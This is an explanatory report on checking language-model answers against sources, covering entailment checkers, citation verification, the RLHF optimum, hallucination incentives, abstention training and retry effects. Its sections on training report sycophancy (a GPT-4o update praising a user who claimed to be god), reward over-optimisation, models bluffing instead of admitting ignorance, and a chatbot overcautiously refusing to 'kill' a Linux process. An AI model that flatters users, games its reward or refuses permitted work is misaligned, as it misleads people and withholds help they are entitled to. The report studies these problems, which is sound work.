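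GauntletScore's results also suggest that splitting text into smaller claims may be worthwhile for long passages but unnecessary for short ones. Its biggest gain was on news summaries of several sentences that were mostly right but contained one wrong detail. It caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, compared with 21 for Reader A, and the AI agents that analyzed the errors attributed much of the difference to reading the summaries one sentence at a time. But on single claims from Wikipedia, it accepted only 71% of the supported ones, compared with Reader A's 88%, often because it rejected fair paraphrases or flagged trivial missing details. Nobody checked the agents' error analysis, so it is weak evidence, but it is consistent with MiniCheck's success on whole sentences.

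### Small checkers and large judges

A checker can judge a claim with a small entailment model, which takes the least compute, or ask a large language model how well the passage supports the claim. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods using the people from FActScore, with each person's Wikipedia page as the reference. A language model wrote a biography from the page, and a small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, divided the biography into claims and labelled each one as factual or not. Chen and colleagues then tested how well an entailment model with 184 million weights and several language models separated the factual claims from the rest. The language models read the page and rated each claim, in some cases five times, with the ratings averaged.

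The small entailment model did as well as the language models or better. Using a larger language model didn't reliably help, and within the Qwen3 family the larger versions were sometimes worse. Chen and colleagues say the language models need more than 100 times as much computation as the entailment model. However, their estimates of 4.9 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations for the entailment model and 1.44 × 10¹³ for gpt-oss-20b give a ratio of about 29. Averaging five ratings would raise the ratio to about 147, which may explain the claim.

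Chen and colleagues assumed perfect retrieval, so the scorer always had a page that contained the answer. The language models in their comparison were fairly small open ones, such as Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, so the experiment doesn't show that a tiny entailment model can match a frontier model. A language model produced the labels, although Chen and colleagues compared a sample with human judgements.

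LLM-AggreFact is better evidence on frontier models because its labels come from people. Three of the leading systems have 27 billion weights, and a version of nimble with 9 billion scores 77.8%. Reader C, the frontier model, scored 79.6% on the sample, using a single prompt that its maker might be able to improve. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* reports that an earlier model with 7 billion weights, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, beat much larger ones, and attributes this to carefully chosen training data. Specialised models of moderate size seem about as good as frontier models at judging a claim against a passage that someone has already found.

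A checker can also use both. GauntletScore consults the expensive Reader C unless the two cheaper models both confidently find a claim supported. In the full test, the cheaper models agreed in this way on 5,911 of the 29,320 claims, and 98.7% of those verdicts were correct. Reader C still had to check about four claims in five, so the saving was modest.

Small general-purpose models can also become less accurate when they see the answer a claim came from. Niwa and colleagues tested four open Japanese models with 8 to 12 billion weights alongside GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. Adding the user's question and the full answer to the prompt made all four open models much less accurate, even though the prompt told them to judge only the one claim. One of them, LLM-jp-4, went from marking 54% of claims as supported to 93%. The two commercial models changed much less. Niwa and colleagues suggest that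 the open models treat the surrounding answer as evidence for the claim. The rewriting step is therefore more important when the judge is a small model, because each claim has to make sense alone.

### When the checker has to find the passages

The LLM-AggreFact benchmark supplies a document with every claim, but a checker that works on finished answers usually has to find its own documents. If the search misses the relevant passage, even a perfect judge cannot return the right verdict.

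Suppose a search finds the deciding passage for 80% of claims, and the judge then keeps 82% of the supported ones. If the checker marks everything else "not found", only 66% of the supported claims will pass (0.80 × 0.82). The search will also fail for a fifth of the contradicted claims. The checker will miss these if the operator lets "not found" claims through, but blocking all "not found" claims would also remove many true ones. The benchmark score of 82% does not account for these search failures.

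Niwa and colleagues measured part of the effect. They gave each model a claim with one of three kinds of evidence: only the passage the annotators had quoted, a longer stretch of the same page, or short extracts from up to ten pages. They scored the verdicts with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the three possible verdicts equal weight, so the results aren't comparable with balanced-accuracy scores.

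| Evidence supplied | Lowest of six models | Highest of six models |
|---|---|---|
| The deciding passage | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| A longer stretch of the page | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 0.46 | 0.71 |

The six models had similar accuracy when given only the deciding passage. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 lost some accuracy when they had to read a longer text but almost none when they had to choose between pages. The weakest model, Llama-3.1-Swallow, fell from 0.69 to 0.46 overall.

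These results still overstate how well a checker would work in practice, because Niwa and colleagues made sure the deciding passage was always among the extracts. They measured how well models pick out the right passage, but not how they do when the search misses it.

Searching can also help, because a claim that the supplied document doesn't support may be supported elsewhere in the corpus. FActScore's annotators, for example, missed some facts that were on a different Wikipedia page. A checker that searches widely could find them. However, a good benchmark score shows only that a checker can judge the passages it is given. To find out why it fails in use, a developer has to look at each step separately. *Factcheck-Bench* (2024) provides human labels for the intermediate steps as well as the final verdict, so a developer can tell whether an error came from the search or the judgement.

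### Checking citations

Citations should be the easiest thing to check. A checker has to establish whether the cited work exists, whether the authors, title and other details are right, and whether the work supports the claim. It can establish the first two by looking the work up in a database, without judging entailment.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests how well automatic tools detect false or incorrect references. The work was prompted by the company GPTZero, which found invented citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The benchmark contains 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are correct. The rest have one of 14 kinds of error, such as a made-up identifier, a title with a word or two changed, or a real paper listed with another paper's authors.

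Twelve language models judged the references from memory, without checking them against documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 16% of the real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% and wrongly flagged 5%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% but wrongly flagged 70%. The main comparison does not include newer models such as Sonnet 5.

Kim and colleagues consider 2% a realistic share of invented citations at a conference. Out of 1,000 references, 20 would then be invented and 980 real. At the rates above, Sonnet 4.6 would catch 18 of the invented ones and wrongly flag about 158 of the real ones, so roughly one flag in ten would be right. Someone has to check every flag, because each one implies that an author invented a reference.

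When GPT-5.1 could search three databases, it caught 97% of the bad references, up from 84%, but it also flagged 48% of the real ones, up from 41%. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned nothing, even though each database lacks many real papers. It was applying the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not listed as nonexistent, to an incomplete corpus. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a work as missing only if several databases lack it, and sending uncertain cases to a person.

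They also tested their own tool, bibtex-updater, which compares references with database records using fixed rules. It caught 82% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 5% of the real ones. When it passed only its uncertain cases to Sonnet 4.6, the combination caught 99% and wrongly flagged 4%. They treat these figures as an upper bound on performance because they developed the tool and the benchmark together.

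Citations that list the wrong authors for a real paper are particularly hard to catch. The median language model detected only 52% of them and 67% of slightly altered titles, compared with at least 81% for each of the other main error types. Kim and colleagues found the same weakness in a separate set of citations that ChatGPT had actually produced and other researchers had checked by hand. In that set, bibtex-updater caught all 139 invented works but only 3 of the 12 real works with wrong authors. GPT-5.1, working from memory, also caught 3 of those 12. Twelve cases are too few for a reliable percentage, but the tool clearly failed because it found the real paper by its title and accepted the citation despite the wrong authors.

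Comparing names and other details automatically is difficult because genuine references are often untidy, with abbreviated names, missing subtitles, or the year of online publication in place of the print year. Most of bibtex-updater's false alarms on the ChatGPT citations came from matching details like these too strictly. A stricter comparison of authors would probably catch more swapped authors but also flag more genuine references.

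People also disagree about what should count as an error. If a reference names a real paper but the wrong conference, some editors would call it a hallucinated citation and others a slip. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on real works with wrong details as false alarms, bibtex-updater did better alone than combined with a language model.

HALLMARK doesn't test whether the cited work supports the claim. To judge that, a checker must again find the relevant passage and decide whether it entails the claim, now within a paper or court ruling that may run to many pages. WiCE, one of the collections in LLM-AggreFact, pairs claims from Wikipedia with their cited sources, and the six leading published systems score between 83% and 87% on it. Here too, the benchmark supplies the text, but in ordinary use the checker must first obtain the cited work, which may be behind a paywall.

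## What training changes in a model's answers

Training changes how likely a model is to give each possible answer. For RLHF, a short calculation gives the probabilities that ideal training would produce and shows how training can make a model less truthful.

### The RLHF objective

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y before RLHF, π(y) the probability afterwards, and r(y) the reward model's score for y. RLHF looks for the π that maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

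Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Both sums run over every possible answer, and the logarithm is natural. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if training changes nothing, and it becomes large when the new model often gives answers that the old one hardly ever gave. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets how heavily divergence is penalized. If the penalty is too small, the model can drift into poor text that still scores well. Lambert mentions repeated text, switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in extremely wrong answers.

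Lambert derives the best possible π in about a dozen steps, but there is a shorter route. Define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β )

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log( π\*(y)/π₀(y) ) + β log Z. If we put this into the objective, the π₀ terms cancel and leave

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π\*(y) )

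The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so π\* is the optimum. Ideal RLHF therefore multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales the results.

### One true answer and one false one

Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a question, a true one with probability 0.6 and a false one with probability 0.4, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. At β = 0.5, the true answer's weight becomes 0.6 × e² ≈ 4.43, while the false answer's stays at 0.4. The true answer's new probability is 4.43/4.83, or about 0.92. Halving β raises it to about 0.99.

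| Answer with the reward of 1 | Chance of the true answer before | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true one | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| The false one | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The false answer never disappears, because a positive probability multiplied by a positive number is never zero. At β = 0.25, about 120 of every 10,000 users who ask will still get it. Removing it entirely would also lower the objective. At β = 0.5, a model that always gave the true answer would score 0.74, the full reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.26, while the optimum scores 0.79.

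The result also depends on the starting probabilities, and rewards help most when the model already gives the right answer fairly often. If the model had begun with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the true answer, the same training at β = 0.25 would raise that chance to about 5%.

In the second row of the table, raters prefer a confident falsehood to a hesitant truth, and the same formula makes the truth rare. This can happen even when raters disagree. Reward models usually represent the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). If raters choose the false answer 60% of the time, its reward is only 0.41 higher than the true answer's. At β = 0.25, that is enough to raise the false answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.77.

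### Where real training departs from the formula

No algorithm can list and reweight every possible answer, so real training works from a sample and may fall short of the optimum. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 answers per prompt from the starting model to work out how much reward was achievable at each level of divergence. They then used PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, and a newer algorithm called GRPO to train a 1-billion-weight model to summarise Reddit posts and a 7-billion-weight model to respond safely to harmful prompts. Even after an extensive search for good settings, both algorithms gained much less reward than was possible for the same divergence. The study covered only small models and two tasks, so the gap may be different for the largest models.

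The formula also treats every prompt separately, whereas a model uses the same weights to answer all of them, so training on some prompts can improve or worsen its answers to others. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although Ouyang and colleagues had very few such prompts in their training data. But RLHF also made the model worse at some reading tests and at translating French into English. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training.

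A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, has the same ideal optimum but trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Its updates only widen the gap between the two answers. According to Lambert, the probability of both often falls, with the rejected one falling further, and some of the lost probability may go to answers that nobody compared. Lambert adds that the practical effect isn't well understood.

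The biggest departure is probably the reward, which only approximates what people want. As training continues, the reward model's scores keep rising, while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines. Lambert calls this over-optimisation and describes a 2022 experiment that split a set of human preferences in half and fitted a reward model to each half. The model in training kept earning higher scores from the first reward model, but its scores from the second stopped rising after about 150,000 training samples.

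Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that an error in the reward multiplies an answer's weight by exp(error/β). If the reward model overrates an answer by 0.5, the answer's weight is 2.7 times too large at β = 0.5 and 7.4 times too large at β = 0.25. A lower β therefore increases both the benefit of a good reward and the harm from a bad one. Averaging several reward models helps, and the remaining loss is proportional to 1/√n for n models, but the proof assumes that their errors cancel out on average. If raters in general like confident answers, all the reward models will probably share that bias, and averaging won't remove it.

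### Truthfulness and flattery

Ouyang and colleagues showed with InstructGPT in 2022 that preference training could make a model more truthful even without a supplied text. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, InstructGPT gave answers that were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3. The result was equally strong on questions that had not been selected because GPT-3 got them wrong. But InstructGPT still made up facts and sometimes treated a question's false premise as true.

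When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it did no better on two tests of social bias. Raters can only reward what they notice, and they notice a well-known myth more easily than a wrong date in an obscure scientist's biography.

Raters can also reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Lambert cites research finding that current RLHF techniques promote it. Preference data can reinforce it by giving too much weight to sounding supportive or confident and too little to accuracy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o that had become extremely sycophantic. In one exchange that Lambert reproduces, a user claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet", and the model called this "incredibly powerful". The episode shows that such a model can get through a major developer's tests, but it doesn't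 establish how common milder flattery is.

Ideally, RLHF reweights the answers to each prompt separately, so it can make a model flatter one user without changing what it tells another. The invented Pellorin chatbot told users who asked neutrally that the limit for the painkiller was five days, but told a user who wanted to take it for ten days that the limit was ten. Training that rewarded agreement could produce this pattern. A checker with the manufacturer's 2025 notice in its corpus would catch the ten-day answer, but a reply that congratulates a user on being a god contains hardly anything to check.

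### Why false answers survive training

Language models give many false answers that please no one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They trace such answers first to the stage in which a model learns to reproduce text, and then to the way developers later score models.

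Suppose every plausible answer is either valid or an error, and "I don't know" counts as valid. Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid answers with the seemingly easier task of recognising them. Their imaginary recognition test consists half of valid answers from the training text and half of errors picked at random. Any language model can take it, by accepting an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If the training text itself contains no errors, then

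error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in recognising − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid answers, and δ is the difference between the total probability of the accepted answers under the model and in its training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after the first stage of training, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would fit the text better.

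The inequality holds because each kind of mistake in recognising valid answers implies errors in writing. If the model wrongly accepts an error, it must give that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes write it. If it wrongly rejects valid answers, a substantial share of the training text lies below the threshold, and the model must give answers below the threshold almost the same total probability as they have in the training text. Valid answers account for only a little of that probability, since few of them are below the threshold and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

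Birthdays are particularly hard for a model. Only one of 365 dates is right for each person, and no pattern connects names with dates, so a model can't recognise a birthday it has never seen. To estimate how many such gaps a model has, Kalai and colleagues count the facts that appear exactly once in the training text. They use Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts appear only once, a model that has just finished the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

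Other errors have different causes. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one D.

False answers are not inevitable. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never make an error. It would imitate the training text poorly, so δ would be large and the inequality would allow an error rate of zero. Later training could in principle make a language model behave more like this program.

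Kalai and colleagues think training often doesn't teach models to admit ignorance because of how people score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure of a date can expect 0.1 points for guessing and none for admitting ignorance, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined scored answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, may give some credit for admitting ignorance, but possibly less than for a decent answer with an invented detail. Searching for documents first doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better on average when the search doesn't find the answer.

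They suggest putting a confidence target t into the instructions for each question. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then expect to lose a point by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), so it should abstain, while one that is 95% sure should answer. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

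The arithmetic is right, but Kalai and colleagues support the claim about later training with a survey of benchmarks, not an experiment that changes the scoring. Although benchmark scores are not training rewards, developers use them to decide which methods and models to keep, so they could plausibly influence how models answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the training itself often uses the same scoring of one point or nothing.

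### Training models to abstain

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, changed the reward and measured the effect. Their models give a confidence score with each answer, and the system passes on only answers above a chosen threshold, leaving the others to a person. For this to work, the model has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. They trained an open model with 7 billion weights, Qwen2.5-7B, in three ways:

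- **Correctness only.** A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, whatever the stated confidence.
- **Correctness and calibration.** The reward also falls by the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. A wrong answer at 90% confidence loses 0.81, and one at 10% loses only 0.01.
- **Ranking.** The training program ranks 1,536 answers by confidence and gives higher-ranked ones more weight, roughly 0.7 in the middle of the ranking and 2.3 at the top tenth. It adds this weight for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one.

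On questions that require combining several facts, the three models were similarly accurate when they had to answer every question, but they differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Among the tenth of answers with the highest confidence, 45.5% were right after correctness-only training, 53.5% with calibration added, and 66.0% after ranking. Luo and colleagues also looked at questions that all three models got right or all three got wrong. The correctness-only model stated an average confidence of 100% when it was right and 98% when it was wrong, compared with 89% and 52% for the ranking model. This fits well with Kalai and colleagues' argument, because a reward that ignores confidence gave the model no incentive to express doubt.

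The results on medical exam questions were less encouraging. All three models answered between 57% and 59% correctly, and Luo and colleagues looked for a threshold that would raise this to 75%. No threshold worked for the correctness-only model. The ranking model reached 78.9% on the test questions, but only by answering 3.0% of them. The model with the calibration reward answered 1.4% and got 72.2% of those right. The test had 1,273 questions, so the two models got about 30 out of 38 and 13 out of 18 right, too few answers to show that one method is better. A hospital using either model would have to pass nearly every question to a doctor.

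A larger model could presumably answer more questions, but this kind of training also needs questions whose answers a program can mark. Luo and colleagues say that open-ended writing and longer conversations are outside its scope, and chatbots do a great deal of both. A checker could supply the reward for some of these answers, but the model would then learn any errors the checker makes.

### How often recent models bluff

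More recent commercial models also differ widely in how readily they abstain. The website Live in the Future lists 2026 results from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions that reports a "hallucination rate" for each model. This is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly; the rest are mostly abstentions. GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 50% and Claude Opus 4.7 36%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

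GPT-5.5's 86% rate of confident wrong answers and the 57% accuracy given on the site can't both be shares of all the questions, since they add up to more than 100%. If the accuracy figure is right, the 86% applies to the remaining 43% of questions. GPT-5.5 would then have answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained on about 6%, which makes 0.65 wrong answers for every right one. The site's ratio of 1.51 comes from dividing 86 by 57.

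That is still a lot of guessing for a strong model. The site's accuracy figures for the other two models look unreliable, so we can't tell how many wrong answers they gave in total. But the gap between 36% and 86% suggests that developers can considerably influence whether a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

### What a fact check can't reach

Many requests aren't for facts. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts for their reward model, 45.6% were requests to generate text, such as a story, and 11.2% were requests for ideas. Only 12.4% were open questions. People may use today's chatbots differently, but a made-up story still contains little to check against reference documents. RLHF can bring the story closer to what the user wanted. Raters also found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints in its instructions more reliably than GPT-3.

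Training can also change a model's tone. Lambert imagines a user panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply tells the user to practise a few times and stop overthinking it. Another acknowledges the stress and suggests choosing one or two main points, practising once, and then resting. Neither contains much that a reference document could contradict, yet many people would find the second more helpful. Raters can compare the two replies as wholes, and training on their preferences can teach the model to write more like the one they prefer.

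Training also influences which requests a model refuses, and it can lead a model to refuse too much or too little. In 2023, when a user asked how to "kill" a Linux process, which means to stop a program, a chatbot replied that it couldn't help harm Linux processes "or any other living being". A checker might flag the claim that a program is alive, but correcting that claim would not remove the refusal. Lambert cautions against blaming RLHF alone for such replies, since they also depended on the instructions developers gave the deployed model and how they balanced safety against helpfulness. The usual remedy is to change the training data, and these refusals have become less common.

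Admitting ignorance is the hardest of these behaviours to judge from outside the model. "I don't know" makes no claim about the world, so a checker has nothing to compare with a document. A checker that looks only for false claims would pass a model that gave this reply to every question. Telling a sensible admission from an unhelpful one requires knowing whether the model could have answered, but a reference corpus shows only whether the corpus itself contains an answer.

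## What happens to an answer that fails the check

A failed check helps the user only if someone acts on it. The checker's operator can flag the doubtful claim, delete it, rewrite it to match the source, withhold the whole answer, or have the model try again. Checkers also reject some true claims, and the operator's response will affect those too.

### Five ways to respond

The invented Pellorin chatbot told a user that he could take up to four tablets a day, while the leaflet gives a limit of three. The operator could respond in any of these ways:

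| Response | What the user gets | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | The full answer, with a warning beside "four a day" | He has to find out which figure is right |
| Delete | The answer without that claim | He has no daily limit, and may not notice the gap |
| Withhold | A message that no answer is available | He also loses the correct advice to take the tablets with food |
| Try again | A new answer, if one passes | He waits longer and may get a different error |
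| Rewrite | "Up to three a day" | Any mistake in the leaflet or the rewriting becomes part of his answer |

Rewriting looks best here because the leaflet contains the right number. Rewriting wouldn't help with the claim that Pellorin also comes as a syrup, which the checker marks "not found", because there is no passage to copy from. Flagging does the least damage when the checker is wrong, since the true claim stays in the answer. But it only helps users who are able and willing to look the claim up.

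Withholding can do harm even when the checker catches every bad item. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) describes a simulation in which language models answered questions using search results, some of which the researchers had corrupted. A verifier replaced doubtful results with a message that the search had found nothing. It caught every corrupt result at all three corruption rates, but when 30% of the results were corrupt, it withheld about half of all results, so it must have withheld many good ones too. Qwen2.5-7B's scores rose by 0.5 to 5.9 points, but a Llama model's fell by 1.7 to 4.8.

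Current models can also be too strict when they write the checks themselves. In *VerifierBench* (2026), models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. Those written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accepted only 1,012 of 1,566 correct outputs. These programs run tests rather than consult documents, but an operator who withheld every output they rejected would have lost more than a third of the correct ones.

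### How many flags are right

Suppose a model's answers contain 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. The checker catches 80 of the false claims and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 true ones, and the operator deletes everything it flags. Users then receive 855 true claims and 20 false ones. If a better model makes only 10 false claims in 1,000 and the checker works at the same rates, the operator deletes about 50 true claims and 8 false ones.

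| | 100 false claims in 1,000 | 10 false claims in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| False claims caught | 80 | 8 |
| True claims flagged | 45 | About 50 |
| Share of delivered claims that are false | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 14% |

The checker is just as good in the second case, and users receive fewer false claims. Retention, the share of true claims that survive the check, is 95% in both cases. But the operator now deletes about six true claims for every false one. That may be worthwhile if the false claims recommend overdoses, but probably isn't if they give the wrong release dates for albums. If the operator flags claims instead of deleting them, about six out of seven warnings will be mistaken, and many users will presumably stop reading them.

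*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports results for a checker run on answers from the RAGTruth collection, in which people had already marked unsupported text. Of 6,921 claims, 1,206 were unsupported. The checker flagged 2,584 claims, of which 1,035 (40%) were unsupported. Deleting every flagged claim would have cut the unsupported share from 17% to 4%, but it would also have removed 1,549 supported claims, more than a quarter of all supported claims. These figures are approximate because the claims were not matched exactly to the human labels.

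An operator can reduce false alarms by moving the checker's threshold, but the checker will then miss more errors. Statistical methods such as conformal factuality can set the threshold to meet a chosen error rate, though they can't remove this trade-off.

### Rejection changes the distribution too

Rejecting answers changes how often users see each answer, but not the model's weights. Suppose the chatbot gives the right daily limit 60% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time. The checker's verdict depends partly on wording, and it passes 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 first answers, the checker passes 57 right ones and 8 wrong ones, and rejects the other 35.

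If the operator withholds rejected answers, 35 of 100 users get no answer. If the model instead retries until an answer passes, all 100 get one, of which about 88 are right and 12 wrong. Retrying therefore gives 31 more users a right answer and 4 more a wrong one.

To write this generally, let π₀(y) be the model's probability of giving answer y, and let v(y) be 1 if the checker accepts y and 0 if it rejects it. The probability that a user who receives an answer receives y is

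π₀(y) v(y) / A, where A = Σ π₀(y) v(y)

The share of answers that pass, A, is 0.65 here. The accepted answers follow the model's output distribution conditioned on acceptance. Rejected answers have a probability of zero, and accepted answers keep their relative frequencies, so an accepted wording that was twice as common as another still is. According to *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025), of all distributions that always pass the check, this one is the closest to the original model, as measured by KL divergence.

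Training can approach the same distribution. If a developer uses the checker's verdict as the reward, with 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, ideal RLHF multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales. Before rescaling, this multiplies the probability of accepted answers by exp(1/β) and leaves that of rejected answers unchanged. In the Pellorin example, rejected answers would fall from 35% of the total to about 1% at β = 0.25, and to about 2 in 100,000 at β = 0.1. Kruszewski and colleagues show that the trained distribution converges on the distribution conditioned on acceptance as β goes to zero. The ideally trained chatbot would still give a wrong limit 12% of the time, because the checker mistakenly accepted those answers and training rewarded them.

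Training on verdicts and checking answers after release can reach much the same distributions, but they differ in when someone judges the answers and whether every answer is judged. A developer who trains on verdicts does the checking before release, so users don't have to wait for it. An operator who checks after release has to check every answer, including retries. If a fraction A of answers pass, retrying until one passes takes 1/A attempts on average, which is about 1.5 here but 100 for a question on which only 1% of answers pass. However, the operator can replace an outdated leaflet and get different verdicts the same day, while the trained model will keep giving the old answer until someone trains it again.

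Training and checking after release also have different results when no answer passes the check. If the model gets a question wrong every time and the checker catches every error, all its answers earn a reward of zero. Ideal training then changes nothing, and the model keeps giving wrong answers. If the checker runs after release, the operator can at least withhold them.

Real training can also miss the conditioned distribution. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a formula for the β that would make a chosen share μ of answers pass:

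1/β = log( μ/(1 − μ) ) + log( (1 − A)/A )

For 90% of answers to pass after training, β should be about 0.23 if a tenth pass before training, and 0.45 if half do. But the formula assumes that the model can represent the ideal distribution. Dymetman shows what can happen when it can't, using a tiny model that writes strings of three symbols. A string passes if its first and last symbols match, which is true of 9 of the 27 possible strings. The model chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it can't reproduce the conditioned distribution. At β = 0.05 it nearly always passed the check, but only by writing the same string 99.3% of the time.

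Commercial language models are far more flexible than this one, but Kruszewski and colleagues cite growing evidence that training on pass-or-fail rewards makes a model's answers less varied. The loss of variety hardly matters for an answer about a daily tablet limit, where one good wording is enough, but it matters more for mathematical proofs, since a difficult theorem may need an unusual approach.

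### Why trying again can backfire

Each retry after a failed check gives the model another chance to produce a false answer that passes. Suppose the model is always wrong about a question, and each wrong answer has a 20% chance of passing the check. If the operator withholds the first answer when it fails, the user has a 20% chance of receiving a false one. If the model instead gets up to ten tries, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

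This calculation assumes that the verdicts are independent. If the model repeated the same sentence and the checker always gave it the same verdict, ten tries would be no more dangerous or useful than one. In practice, the wording and some of the verdicts vary, so the effect of ten tries is probably between these two cases.

With each retry, questions the model can't answer also make up a larger share of those that remain. Suppose the model always gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and the other 100 wrong. If the checker passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the model first retries 45 questions it can answer and 80 it can't.

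| Attempt | Right answers delivered | Wrong answers delivered | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 855 | 20 | 2% |
| Second | 43 | 16 | 27% |
| Third | 2 | 13 | 86% |

The second attempt recovers most of the right answers that the checker had wrongly rejected. Hardly any are left by the third, and most of the answers that pass then are wrong. After three attempts, users have received nearly all 900 right answers, but 5% of everything delivered is wrong, compared with 2% after one attempt. The second attempt adds 43 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so if a wrong answer does as much harm as four right ones do good, even that attempt is harmful overall (43 − 4 × 16 = −21).

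Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming problems. Each model wrote at least 200 solutions to every problem in a benchmark called HumanEval. The benchmark's own tests served as the checker, and a larger set of tests, which the models didn't see, showed whether a program was correct. A correct program earned 1 point, and an incorrect one that passed the benchmark's tests lost a chosen number of points. When the loss was 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in this comparison, even if the computation needed for extra attempts was ignored. When the loss was large enough, the best number was zero.

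Retrying also can't raise accuracy above the share of passing answers that are right. For several weaker models, Stroebl and colleagues found that this limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy on its first attempt, so no number of retries would have let them match it. The models are old, but the argument applies to any model. The details might differ for source checking, because the tests in this study never rejected a right answer. A source checker rejects many, so a second attempt has more right answers to recover.

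Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a single question. Let s be the chance that an answer passes, and a the chance that it is both right and passes. If attempts are independent, the chance of delivering a right answer within N attempts is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

In the Pellorin example, a is 0.57 and s is 0.65. The chance of a right answer is 57% with one attempt and 84% with three, but it can't exceed a/s, or 88%, however many attempts are made.

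The formula has to be applied to each question separately, because averaging over questions of different difficulty gives misleading results. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024, was correct in 27% of its attempts at 128 mathematics problems. Ten tries produced at least one correct solution 61% of the time, rather than the 96% expected if all the problems were equally hard, because the model almost never solved 44 of them.

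More checking doesn't necessarily help either. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models, acting as judges, on 11,015 wrong answers to another set of mathematics problems, MATH-500. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On this set, a majority of nine verdicts was no better than a single verdict, although it raised success by up to 4.8 percentage points on difficult science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less.

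Better models can also make errors that are harder to catch. In the same programming benchmark, the basic tests missed 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. GPT-4o made far fewer errors, so its passing solutions were still more likely to be right than Vicuna-7B's. But a checker's miss rate measured on one model may not hold for the next.

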